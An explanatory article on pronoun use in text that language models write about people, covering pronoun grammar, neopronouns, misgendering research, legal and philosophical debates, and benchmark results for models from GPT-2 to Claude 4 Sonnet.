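# Controlling pronoun use in text that language models write about people

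## What does it take to use someone's pronouns correctly?

Third-person pronouns, such as *he*, *she* and *they*, stand in for a person's name once a text has introduced that person. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, now write a great deal of text about people, including biographies, headlines and summaries. They sometimes use the wrong pronouns, most often for people who use *they* or a newer pronoun such as *xe*. The two usual remedies are telling the model beforehand which pronouns to use and correcting its text afterwards. Both require some grammar and knowledge of what the person wants.

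A person's stated pronouns are the ones they have said others should use for them. Many research papers call these "preferred pronouns". The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* advises reporters against that phrase, on the grounds that a person's pronouns are no more a preference than the spelling of their name. It reserves "preferred" for someone who uses several sets of pronouns and likes one best.

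### The five forms

An English pronoun is a set of five forms, and the place in the sentence determines which one a writer needs.

| Form | Example | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ___ wrote a book. | he | she | they | xe |
| Object | I called ___. | him | her | them | xem |
| Dependent possessive (before a noun) | I read ___ book. | his | her | their | xyr |
| Independent possessive (standing alone) | The book is ___. | his | hers | theirs | xyrs |
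| Reflexive | Robin taught ___ to type. | himself | herself | themself or themselves | xemself |

Two words in the table each have two grammatical roles. *Her* is both an object ("I called her") and a dependent possessive ("her book"), while *his* is both kinds of possessive ("his book", "the book is his"). *They* and *xe* have a different form for each role. Someone who changes *her* to a form of *they* therefore has to work out from the sentence whether *them* or *their* is right, and automatic replacement often gets this wrong.

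Using a pronoun correctly means getting all five forms right. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a 2021 model. The researchers told the model all five forms of *xe* as the pronouns of a person named Aamari and had it fill the gap in five sentences, one for each form. GPT-J answered *he*, *her*, *their*, *his* and *xemself*. Only the last was correct, and the four wrong answers came from three different pronouns. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-J, but a text can still have one form right and the next one wrong.

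### Singular *they* and its verbs

English speakers have used *they* for one person since the 14th century, mostly for someone unknown or unspecified ("somebody left their umbrella"). Its use for a named person who has asked for it spread only in the early 21st century.

Singular *they* takes plural verbs, so the correct form is "they are", not "they is". *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (Out magazine, 2019) notes that *you* also takes "are" when it refers to one person. The association's style rules accept both *themself* and *themselves*. The Trans Journalists Association also allows both, but finds *themself* clearer for one person.

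A name takes a singular verb even when the person's pronoun is "they", so verbs have to switch between singular and plural within a passage about the same person: "Robin is a chemist. They are based in Leeds, and Robin teaches there too." This matching of verbs to their subjects is called agreement. It can affect several verbs, including ones that aren't next to the pronoun, as when "She often travels and rarely sleeps" becomes "They often travel and rarely sleep". The problem is rare in the past tense, where only *was* and *were* differ and other verbs keep the same form, as in "she wrote" and "they wrote".

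### Neopronouns

A neopronoun is a newer third-person pronoun, such as *xe*, *ze* or *fae*. The term dates only from the 2010s, but the American composer Charles Crosby Converse proposed *thon* in 1858, and the Merriam-Webster dictionary included it from 1934 to 1961. Neopronouns usually take singular verbs, as *he* and *she* do ("xe is", "xe writes"), so in that respect *she* is easier to replace with a neopronoun than with *they*.

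People often state only two forms of their pronoun, as in "she/her". Any fluent reader can supply the other three, but may not be able to do so for a neopronoun. Some people who use *xe* write *xyr* for the possessive and others write *xer*, and *ze* may go with *zir* or *hir*. A reader who sees only "xe/xem" can't know which possessive to use, so it is safest to ask for the whole set. Hossain and colleagues tested eleven pronoun sets, eight of them neopronouns, and picked one version of any set that had variants. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) reused the same eleven in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*. Some of these sets overlap because *em* is the object form of both *e* and *ey*, so the word alone does not identify the set. Both groups warn that their list is incomplete because people keep coining new forms.

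### People with more than one set

A form with one box for pronouns would misdescribe many of the people most likely to care about the answer. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* reports on 12,174 transgender and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24 in the United States, who answered a survey in 2024. (A nonbinary person has a gender other than man or woman.) The answers divided as follows:

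- 19% used only *he* and 13% only *she*
- 15% used only *they*
- 13% used *he* and *they*, and another 13% *she* and *they*
- 17% accepted all or any pronouns
- 10% used some other pronoun

So at least 43% used more than one set. In the last group, the most common answers were *it/its* and versions of *xe* and *ze*, but some people wanted only their name instead of pronouns, and some said that their pronouns change. The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention organisation for LGBTQ+ young people, recruited respondents through social media advertisements, so the shares indicate the variety of pronouns people use but are not precise population estimates.

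Pronouns can also depend on the setting. A person may go by *they* among friends but ask a newspaper to print *she*, and the Trans Journalists Association tells reporters to respect such a request because safety may be at stake. Someone who uses "he/they" may want one set throughout an article or a mixture of the two, and the only way to find out is to ask. In *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*, a theoretical paper on how people learn each other's pronouns, Jacobs and Grobol (2025) argue that the words for referring to someone are neither fixed nor inherent to that person. They say an ideal system would accept pronouns that were new to it, let a person alternate between sets or use different ones in different languages, and adapt to a change quickly, perhaps after a single example.

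A person's pronouns do not reveal their gender. Many nonbinary people use *he* or *she*, and not everyone who uses *she* is a woman. Hossain and colleagues point out that people who use neopronouns such as *xe* may still be men or women. A system also cannot infer a person's pronouns from the fact that they are nonbinary.

### Misgendering and gendering

Misgendering is referring to someone, deliberately or not, with a pronoun, noun, title or name that does not fit the gender they identify with. Gendering is using a gendered word for a person when the source text gives no sign of their gender. To measure both, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, built a collection of 640 short English texts. They tell the two apart by comparing a model's input with its output, counting it as gendering if the output adds a *he* or *she* for which the input gave no basis, and as misgendering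 if the output changes a gendered word so that it refers to a different gender.

One of their examples began as a message about a social worker who had visited to discuss changes to a grandmother's house. The message used no pronoun for the social worker. When asked in April 2025 to make it funnier, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash referred to the social worker as "her" and "the nice lady". This is gendering even if the social worker was a woman, because nothing in the message indicated the social worker's gender.

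Misgendering is hard to distinguish from gendering when the source text says *they*. Another message used *they* throughout for a Mrs. Thompson, who had "been on top of everything". OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote it as a news item that used *she* for Mrs. Thompson, except inside a quotation, which kept *they*. Kotek and colleagues discuss this case as misgendering, but in their list of findings they count a change from *they* to *she* as gendering. Both labels are defensible, because the message doesn't show why its writer used *they*. If it is Mrs. Thompson's pronoun, the rewrite misgendered that person, but if the writer merely used it out of habit, the rewrite added a guess about gender.

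The two errors can also occur together. Suppose a conference organiser gives a model the CV of Robin Hale, a chemist, and asks for a short biography for the programme. Robin uses *they*, but the CV does not list their pronouns. The draft begins "She is a chemist". The model has gendered Robin with no basis in the CV, and Robin will be misgendered when they read the programme.

### Words other than pronouns

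A text can get every pronoun right and still misgender someone. "Robin Hale, the actress, said they were delighted" does so with the noun *actress*. Kinship terms such as *son* and *wife* and titles such as *Mr* and *Ms* also carry gender.

A person's title can't be inferred from their pronouns or gender identity. The Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey run by a volunteer, had 43,096 respondents, all of whom confirmed that they were not solely and completely a man or a woman. Asked which title they would want in a letter, 42.6% chose none, 14.7% the gender-neutral *Mx*, 11.0% *Mr* and 5.6% *Ms*. A program that gave *Mx* to all of them would therefore have given most of them a title they had not chosen. The respondents chose to take part, and three quarters were 30 or younger, so the figures may not carry over to other groups. Jacobs and Grobol also mention basic text-processing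 tools that still do not handle "Mx." flexibly.

Names matter as well. A deadname is a former name that a person, usually a transgender person, no longer uses. A transgender person's legal name is not necessarily a deadname, since many change their names legally and some never change their names at all. The Trans Journalists Association says there is never a reason to publish a deadname without the person's express permission, and warns that doing so can endanger them. It also asks reporters to use a person's current name and pronouns when writing about their past, unless the person wants otherwise. A biography of Robin would therefore say "they grew up in Hull", whatever people called Robin at the time.

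*They* might look like a way to avoid all these errors, but it can misgender too. A transgender woman who has asked for *she* and keeps reading *they* has not received what she asked for, and she may well notice that other women in the same text get *she*. The Trans Journalists Association calls such use inaccurate, and rejects *they* as an automatic substitute for a neopronoun. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Their scoring accepts neutral pronouns in the output, but only because none of their texts involves a person who has explicitly asked for *he* or *she*; they propose changing the rule for any collection that does. Leaving pronouns out altogether is no better when the person's pronouns are known, since the repeated name tends to draw more attention than *they* would. (Newsrooms differ on what to write when nobody knows the pronouns.)

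### How a model writes, and where to step in

A language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user or an application gives it, such as a question, an instruction or a document to summarise. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word such as *she* is usually a single token, while a rare one such as *xyr* may take several. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text until it has produced, for example, a whole biography.

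The model therefore computes the odds of *they*, *she* and *he* again each time the text reaches a place where a pronoun for Robin could go, and everything earlier in the text affects those odds. The same prompt can also produce *they* in one run and *she* in the next, because the software often picks at random among the more likely tokens.

A regular expression is a much simpler tool, a search pattern that finds strings of characters so that a program can replace them. The pattern `he` finds those two letters anywhere, including inside "chemist", so replacing them with "they" would produce "ctheymist". The pattern `\bhe\b` finds them only as a separate word, since `\b` marks the edge of a word. A regular expression gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, but it only matches characters and has no information about whom a pronoun refers to.

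Coreference is the link between words that refer to the same person, such as a name and a later *she*. In "Robin thanked Maria before she left the stage", a reader who knows that Robin uses *they* and Maria uses *she* will infer that Maria left. A program that replaced every *she* would misgender Maria. Singular *they* makes the links harder to follow because the same word also refers to groups, as *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) points out. Kotek and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash had mistaken singular *they* for a plural when rewriting text. One source text introduced a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and then said "They seem fine", but the rewrite changed him to a family, "the Jacksons".

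People who use a finished model can control its pronouns before or after it generates text. Before generation, they can add to the prompt a fact about one person ("Robin Hale uses they/them") or a guardrail, a standing instruction that goes into every prompt to prevent misgendering. Either addition makes the right pronoun more likely at each step of generation, but wrong ones remain possible. After generation, they can use regular expressions or a second language model to change the text, which is called post-hoc correction. Because the text already exists, a program can check every pronoun before anyone reads it, provided that the program can tell which ones refer to Robin.

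## What harm does misgendering do, and what is disputed about it?

Most research on the harm of misgendering consists of surveys and interviews in which transgender and nonbinary people describe how others refer to them. These studies cover misgendering by relatives, colleagues and strangers, so it is an inference that their results also apply to text from a language model. Health surveys cannot settle the separate question of whether anyone has a duty to use another person's stated pronouns.

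### Anxiety, depression and wellbeing

Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, analysed a 2019 survey of transgender and nonbinary people aged 14 and over. Of the 1,091 nonbinary respondents, 59% said that people misgendered them daily, compared with 25% of respondents who were men or women. Among nonbinary respondents who had asked others to use different pronouns for them, 76% of those who went only by *they* reported daily misgendering, compared with 14% of those who went only by *he*. When misgendered, 58% of nonbinary respondents were very or quite upset, but only 13% corrected the other person most or all of the time.

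The researchers then compared health scores. The table shows how much the scores of two groups differed from those of the people who reported daily misgendering, before and after adjusting for age, income, disability, social support and several other factors. Bold marks the statistically significant differences, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Score | Weekly or monthly: before | Weekly or monthly: adjusted | Yearly or less: before | Yearly or less: adjusted |
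|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 20) | **−0.80** | **−0.56** | **−1.66** | −0.73 |
| Depression (0 to 30) | −0.45 | +0.02 | **−2.38** | −0.42 |
| Psychological wellbeing (1 to 5) | +0.09 | +0.02 | **+0.18** | +0.03 |

Only one difference remained significant after the adjustment. People who reported weekly or monthly misgendering scored 0.56 points lower on anxiety than those who reported it daily, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). Jacobsen and colleagues call this effect small and were surprised to find no effect on depression, given how upsetting most respondents found being misgendered.

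The study may have missed a larger effect. Only 118 people reported being misgendered once a year or less, too few for a precise estimate. The survey asked about misgendering "in general" but about symptoms over the past week or two, so it could have missed distress that had already faded. The adjustment for social support is also debatable. If misgendering weakens relationships, and weaker relationships lead to depression, then adjusting for social support removes part of the harm from the estimate.

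Each respondent answered only once, so the data cannot show whether misgendering or distress came first, and anxious people may notice or remember misgendering more. Hiding one's identity could also contribute to both, because hiding may be stressful in itself and leaves other people with the wrong pronoun. Of the people who always had to use a different name or pronoun depending on where they were, 84% reported daily misgendering, compared with 24% of those who never had to. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend daily diary studies, which could show whether a person feels worse after a particular incident.

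Other surveys also link misgendering to psychological symptoms, though not always the same ones. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an earlier study by McLemore that linked misgendering with depression and stress but not with anxiety. Its sample was mostly transgender men and women, and it did not adjust for other factors. *Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* (2024) is also based on a single survey, of 610 people in the United States and Canada. Those who experienced more misgendering had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and a sense of pride or community did not significantly weaken the link.

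Papers on language models sometimes state the harm more strongly. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) says that continuous misgendering could lead to depression and suicidality, citing Jacobsen and colleagues. Jacobsen and colleagues review other studies that report such links, but their own adjusted results show no significant association with depression, and they did not analyse suicidality.

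### Misgendering at work

*Burned out by the binary* (2024) is based on interviews with 29 nonbinary employees in the United States, aged 20 to 42. The interviewees connected misgendering with all three components of burnout: exhaustion, detachment from the job and the people in it, and a feeling of no longer being able to do the work well. One had stopped introducing themself to new members of a team with high turnover, because correcting people was exhausting. Another, who worked in retail, let customers steal and did only the minimum needed to keep the job, and a third had quit.

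Much of the strain came before or after the misgendering, as interviewees expected it, decided whether to correct it and dealt with the response. Even a kind response could be tiring. One interviewee described colleagues who apologised so much that the interviewee ended up consoling them. Support from colleagues and supervisors helped.

The interviews explain how misgendering could wear someone down, but they cannot show how common this is or how large the effect is. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts and earlier interviewees. They initially asked about working life in general, and added questions on burnout after several interviewees raised it. This makes it less likely that the researchers' questions suggested the idea, although they did ask later interviewees about burnout directly.

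*Exposure to Inclusive Language and Well Being at Work Among Transgender Employees* (2022) summarises a survey by Huffman and colleagues of 263 gender-diverse people in the United States. Those whose colleagues used the correct pronouns and titles felt more supported at work, and people who felt more supported were more satisfied with their jobs and lives. According to the paper, research on transgender adults is relatively scarce and relies mostly on interviews.

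### Harms that a symptom scale does not measure

The philosophical article *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (2020) says that misgendering causes psychological harm, damages self-respect, and deprives transgender people of words with which to define their own gender. The last two objections do not depend on whether misgendering makes people ill.

Misgendering can also reveal private information. If a woman's colleagues do not know that she is transgender, a staff profile that calls her *he* may tell them, and some people become violent when they find out. Printing a pronoun that someone uses only among friends can also reveal what they have kept private.

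Legal scholars have compared misgendering with older ways of withholding respect. In the 1960s Mary Hamilton, a Black woman, refused to answer an Alabama prosecutor who addressed her in court as "Mary", when he would have called a white woman "Miss". The state's lawyers dismissed her complaint as a matter of etiquette. The comparison is most convincing when a speaker knows a person's pronouns and refuses to use them. A language model has no such motive, so it is more natural to accuse whoever publishes its text unchecked of disrespect. But if misgendering reveals that someone is transgender, the disclosure does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

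### What generated text adds

A model that tends to write *she* for people like Robin Hale can repeat the error in every biography, programme and press release that people ask it to write, whereas a colleague who gets Robin's pronouns wrong affects only a few conversations. Nothing in the model's text shows that the pronoun was a guess. Other people may then copy the error, for example when a newspaper profile or another model's summary draws on a conference biography.

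In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) hypothesize a cycle in which models learn from text that mostly leaves out or misgenders nonbinary people, then reproduce the pattern. Readers would take the output as reliable, and writers and later models would pick the pattern up again. The researchers did not measure the cycle itself.

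They also surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI, and had them try three kinds of language software: one that finds names in a text, one that works out coreference, and one that translates. For each kind, more than 84% of respondents could think of an undesirable outcome for nonbinary people. They rated the possible harm from translation as the most severe. Their examples included:

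- a program that fills in a lease with *he* or *she* for a tenant who uses *they*, so that the tenant has to sign a document that misgenders them
- a ranking system that undercounts mentions of a researcher because it does not recognise *xe*
- a system that combines information from different settings and so reveals that someone is transgender, or publishes their deadname.

The respondents foresaw these harms, but the survey does not show how often they occur. All but two of the respondents were white, and most lived in the United States, Canada or western Europe. Dev and colleagues describe the survey mainly as a trial of its design.

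Erasure means making nonbinary people invisible or treating their identities as invalid. It happens when a system cannot produce a person's pronouns at all. Dev and colleagues tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, with pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick." They varied the name, the details and the pronoun in the first sentence, and counted how often the model ranked the matching pronoun first for the gap. It did so in 86% of cases for *he*, 79% for *she*, 52% for *they* and none for *xe* or *ze*. The test may understate BERT's performance on *they*, because the word after the gap in this pattern is "was", which does not agree with *they*. *Xe* and *ze* don't have this problem. Much more capable models have since replaced BERT, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

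The researchers found one likely reason in the text such models learn from. The English Wikipedia of March 2021 contained more than 15 million uses of *he* but only about 4,500 of *xe*, and most of those 4,500 referred to a company called Xe.

Writing assistants can remove correct pronouns from a person's text. *Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024) shows Grammarly marking *xe* as an error and suggesting *he*. Some respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues expected that automatic grading might similarly take marks off a student for using singular *they* or a neopronoun.

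### The case for using stated pronouns

In *If someone wants to be called they and not he or she*, the philosophers Dembroff and Wodak argue that it is wrong to use pronouns that deny someone's identity. They answer the complaint about grammar by saying that doing what is right sometimes means challenging a legal rule, and they see no reason to treat grammatical rules differently.

Another argument compares pronouns to names. Most people will call a colleague Bob if he asks them to, even though the name on his passport is Robert, and will switch to a new surname after a wedding. Proponents think speakers should extend the same courtesy to pronouns, since it takes little effort and may matter a good deal to the other person. Opponents accept the courtesy for names but deny that pronouns are similar, because they think that a speaker who uses a pronoun is also making a claim about the person.

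### Objections from free speech

The psychologist Jordan Peterson does not accept that other people have a right to decide which pronouns he uses for them. Dembroff and Wodak quote him on this in a version of their article that News Sniffer archived. He objects to compulsion, and someone could share that objection while voluntarily using people's stated pronouns.

In the United States, the legal argument depends on what a rule requires. Colorado, Washington State and the District of Columbia have treated deliberate misgendering as possible evidence of workplace harassment. Critics say such rules punish speech for its content. Defenders reply that the rules target abusive conduct towards a particular colleague, who cannot easily walk away, and leave employees free to express their opinions about gender. New York City has gone further and required employers to use a person's stated pronouns.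 Critics call this compelled speech because it makes people express a view they may reject. Defenders answer that the employee, not the government, chooses the words, and that few listeners take politeness at work as a statement of belief.

*Beyond Offense*, a law review article, argues that the free-speech protection in the First Amendment of the US Constitution does not cover deliberate misgendering. It also notes that free-speech rulings depend heavily on where judges draw lines and on their value judgements, so it is hard to predict whether a court would uphold any particular rule.

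Free speech is less of an issue when a model writes a biography from scratch, because nobody has to say anything against their convictions. It matters more when a program changes text that a person wrote. A writing assistant that replaced every *she* with *they* without asking would attribute words to its user that the user didn't choose. Researchers have asked gender-diverse people whether they want automatic correction.

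### Should pronouns track sex?

Another objection is that calling a person *she* commits the speaker to the claim that the person is female, because English speakers learn early that *she* is for females and *he* for males. On this view, a speaker who uses *she* for a transgender woman but believes that she is male is saying something they believe to be false. Some who hold this view also object to *they* for a named person, arguing that it obscures information and invites confusion with the plural.

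Philosophers disagree about what gendered words mean. Some think "woman" refers to biology, while others think it refers to a social position or to a person's own sense of identity. The same dispute applies to the pronoun *she*. Even if *she* once referred only to sex, that would not settle how people ought to use it now. On an intermediate view, a speaker may reject how someone identifies, but only if this does not harm them, expose private facts or injure their dignity.

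For most people, a rule based on sex and a rule based on stated pronouns give the same pronoun. Where they differ, the rule based on sex is hard to apply to text, because a CV or news report seldom states anyone's sex and a model would have to guess it from a name or job title. A correct guess could disclose that a person is transgender. Stated pronouns are easier to record and check, a practical advantage that does not depend on the philosophical argument.

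People also disagree about inclusive writing in languages other than English. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language they studied to rate guidance on inclusive writing from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.2, with 4.7 for English, 3.7 for the German of Germany and 3.4 for Hebrew. German speakers disagreed mainly about placing an asterisk inside a noun to include all genders, which the body that regulates German spelling has not accepted. Some participants expected readers to reject inclusive wording as political correctness, while others found it ungrammatical or tiring to read. Three quarters of the participants had training in linguistics, so the scores do not represent public opinion.

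### *They* for everyone

In their 2018 paper *He/She/They/Ze*, Dembroff and Wodak defend two claims. The moderate one is that people have a duty not to use *he* or *she* for someone who is genderqueer, a term for people who do not identify as men or as women. They argue that it was gravely wrong for Mark Latham, an Australian politician, to call Catherine McGregor, a transgender woman, *he*, and that by analogy it is just as wrong to call the genderqueer musician Angel Haze *he* or *she*. The claim is stated so broadly that it fits poorly with nonbinary people who ask for *he* or *she*. The duty is also only to avoid certain words, which is weaker than a duty to use the pronoun a person has chosen.

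Dembroff and Wodak give three arguments for the radical claim that people should not use gender-specific pronouns for anyone. First, any system that sorts people by gender can treat some of them worse and can sort them wrongly. Second, *he* and *she* compromise privacy by revealing a person's gender even when it is irrelevant to the subject. Third, constantly marking gender reinforces essentialism, the belief that men and women have fixed and different natures.

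The proposal would make a language model's task much simpler, because the model could write *they* for everybody without knowing anyone's pronouns. But it conflicts with what many people ask for now, including those in the Trevor Project's survey who used only *he* or only *she*. The sociologist Abigail Saguy and Juliet Williams made a similar proposal, and others disagreed in print. The title of their reply, written with Dembroff and Wodak, allows for a gradual change: *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*.

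Using *they* only for some people singles them out, which using it for everyone would at least avoid. Withholding *they* from one person can also hurt. One of the employees interviewed about burnout had a manager who said *they* for almost everybody, including colleagues who were not transgender, but would not use it for the one person who had asked.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, includes among its examples of ideological bias an AI model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse (White House, 2025). Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* traces the example to Google's Gemini. In 2024, users had asked Gemini about misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, in that situation.

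The example concerns moral advice in an invented emergency, not the pronoun a model writes in a biography. People who think misgendering is wrong can still think nuclear war is worse. An instruction that only forbids misgendering may leave a model with no basis for weighing it against nuclear war, so the instruction's wording matters even in far-fetched cases.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order too broadly when it says that the order prohibits AI models that promote a list of concepts including "transgenderism". The order restricts what federal agencies may buy, and in it the White House says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Companies that sell to the government may still choose to offer all their customers the same model.

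The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises an order that requires agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output. The order instructs the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on applying the principles, and allows exceptions for national security systems.

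The two principles alone do not determine which pronoun a model should write. Someone who thinks pronouns state a person's sex could regard *they* for Robin Hale as an ideological judgement, while someone who thinks pronouns are like names would call *they* accurate and *she* an error.

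## How often do models use the wrong pronoun?

Published error rates range from zero to more than 90%. Most of the high rates come from older models, but the rate also depends on the task. The task is easier when the prompt states the person's pronouns, as in "Robin uses they/them", than when it contains only a CV without pronouns and the model has to guess the pronouns or avoid using any. Filling one gap in a sentence is also easier than writing a biography.

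### Filling a gap when the prompt states the pronouns

One item in the 2023 test by Hossain and colleagues is about Aamari, who uses *xe*: "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The right answer is *xem*. For most of the models, the researchers filled the gap with each of the eleven object forms in turn (*him*, *her*, *them*, *xem* and so on) and counted the version to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The test had 3.8 million items, which combined ten sentences for each grammatical form, 500 names and several ways of stating the pronouns.

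They tested 19 models from between 2019 and early 2023, the largest with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns during training). On average, the models chose correctly in 75.9% of items with *he* or *she*, 34.2% with *they* and 7.7% with neopronouns. A random choice among eleven forms would be right about 9% of the time, so on neopronouns the models did worse than chance. (*Do They Understand Them?* quotes 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns, from another version of the paper.)

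Accuracy with *they* varied widely between models. The smallest version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, chose *they* correctly in 21.2% of items and the largest in 94.2%. Some models could therefore use a stated *they* quite reliably by 2023, at least when filling one gap at a time. No model was nearly as accurate with neopronouns. The highest average was 18.1%, for *thon*, and the lowest was 1.0%, for *vi*.

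A person's name often outweighed the stated pronoun. The models chose a stated *she* in 91.4% of items with typically female names, but in only 44.2% with typically male ones. For *he*, the figures were 92.1% with male names and 34.7% with female names. The models would usually have chosen the wrong pronoun for a transgender man who had kept a typically female name, even with his pronouns in the prompt.

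The way the prompt stated the pronouns also affected the score, but differently for neopronouns and *they*. Neopronouns scored higher when the prompt used a full sentence ("Aamari's pronouns are ...") than when it put them in brackets after the name, at 9.5% against 5.9%. For *they*, brackets worked better, at 40.9% against 27.4%. Listing all five forms of the pronoun instead of two raised the score for neopronouns from 4.8% to 9.4% and slightly lowered it for *they*.

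Hossain and colleagues also gave three of the models solved examples before each item. With twenty examples, the score of Meta's LLaMA-7B on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, the study's best result for those pronouns. GPT-J's score peaked at 45.4% with six examples and fell to 30.5% with twenty. Examples could also lower scores on *they*, as when LLaMA-7B's fell from 92.5% without examples to 66.1% with two, and recovered only to 80.7% with twenty. The examples used different pronouns from the item, which may have made the model less likely to choose *they*.

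These scores are now out of date. *Do They Understand Them?* repeats the test with five models as they were in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are averages of the published scores for the eight neopronouns.

| Model | *he* | *she* | *they* | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
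| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The old ranking of pronouns did not hold for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet was right every time with *xe* and least accurate with *he*. The two Qwen models were still much less accurate with neopronouns than with *he* and *she*.

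DeepSeek-V3 is the odd case, getting a stated *he* wrong four times out of five. It may have had trouble with the format of the question, since examples alone raised its score on *he* to 77.9%. *Do They Understand Them?* suggests that it may have had less English in its training data, but that is unlikely to explain so many errors.

The models got some pronoun forms right more often than others. Without examples, GPT-4o correctly filled 99.5% of gaps that needed a subject pronoun and 90.4% of those that needed a reflexive. Qwen-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.2% for subject pronouns to 34.2% for independent possessives such as *theirs* or *xyrs*.

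An accuracy of 97% per gap can still leave errors in many longer texts. If each pronoun had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 74% of biographies with ten pronouns would be free of errors. The true share could well be higher, because each correct pronoun in a text makes the next one more likely to be correct, but a gap test cannot measure this.

### Continuing a biography that already uses the pronouns

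Prompts often use a person's pronouns without stating what they are. Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, tested this situation with TANGO, a collection of 2,880 opening sentences adapted from biographies and other pages on the user-written Nonbinary Wiki. One begins, "Casey is an American actor and they are known for ..." The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the model's first pronoun belongs to the same set as the one in the opening. The openings cover *he*, *she*, *they* and the neopronouns *xe*, *ey* and *fae*.

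The researchers also had people judge 1,200 of the continuations. According to these judges, the models kept to the person's pronouns in the following shares of texts:

| Model | *he* or *she* | *they* | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |

OPT's result for neopronouns is too flattering, because the model often just repeated the opening. All three were small models even for their time.

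When these models used the wrong pronoun, they usually wrote *he* or *she*, and openings with *xe* mostly led to *he*. They sometimes treated *fae* as a noun (the word can also mean "fairy"). When *fae* was a subject, they put "the" or "a" before it 43% of the time.

All three models also scored lower on *they* after a name than after a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra", by between 1 and 44 percentage points. Ovalle and colleagues point to studies in which human readers also found *they* easier to accept for a stranger than for a named person. Biographies and profiles are about named people, which is the harder case for *they*.

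ChatGPT, then newly released, did far better. It kept to *he* and *she* in 96% of texts, to *they* in 95% and to neopronouns in 74%. So as early as 2023, a leading model could usually keep using *they* for someone after seeing the word used for that person. However, the test checked only the first pronoun in each text, so it didn't count later mistakes.

Shan and colleagues extended this test in 2025. They took 200 TANGO openings, wrote eleven versions of each, one for each pronoun set, added "and" at the end and had 22 models continue the text. They measured the share of pronouns in the continuation that came from the right set. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75% over the eleven sets, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-4 65%. GPT-2 averaged 22% and Zephyr, a small open model from 2023, 19%. They ran Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and GPT-4o and GPT-4 in the summer of 2024.

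Most large models exceeded 90% on *he* and *she*, and the best ones also did so on *they*. Shan and colleagues write that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 50% on neopronouns such as *ae*, *co*, *ze* and *thon*, but their averages imply higher scores for the top two models. Even with perfect scores on *he*, *she* and *they*, Claude 4 Sonnet would need about 66% on the eight neopronouns to reach its average of 75%, and GPT-4o would need about 63% to reach its own average.

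They also combine the eleven results into a consistency score:

consistency = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

A model scores 1 for consistency if it does equally well or equally badly on every set, so the average is the more useful figure. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.80 and GPT-2 scored 0.27. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.67, the same as Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which fits the suspicion that the question format caused its poor result in the gap test.

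GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet got about 97% of the gaps right but only about 75% of the continuations. Part of the difference arises because the prompt in the gap test lists the forms of the pronoun, whereas an opening sentence may contain only one or two of them. In one opening, an auditor would read a book "by emself". *Emself* belongs to both *e* and *ey*, so the opening didn't show which of the two to use next.

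The other part comes from the scoring, which counts missing pronouns together with wrong ones. GPT-4o continued the sentence about the auditor without using a pronoun, and Shan and colleagues counted this as an omission. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored poorly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronouns. Leaving out a pronoun may sound stiff, but it is a much smaller fault than using the wrong one, so the combined score overstates how often these models misgender.

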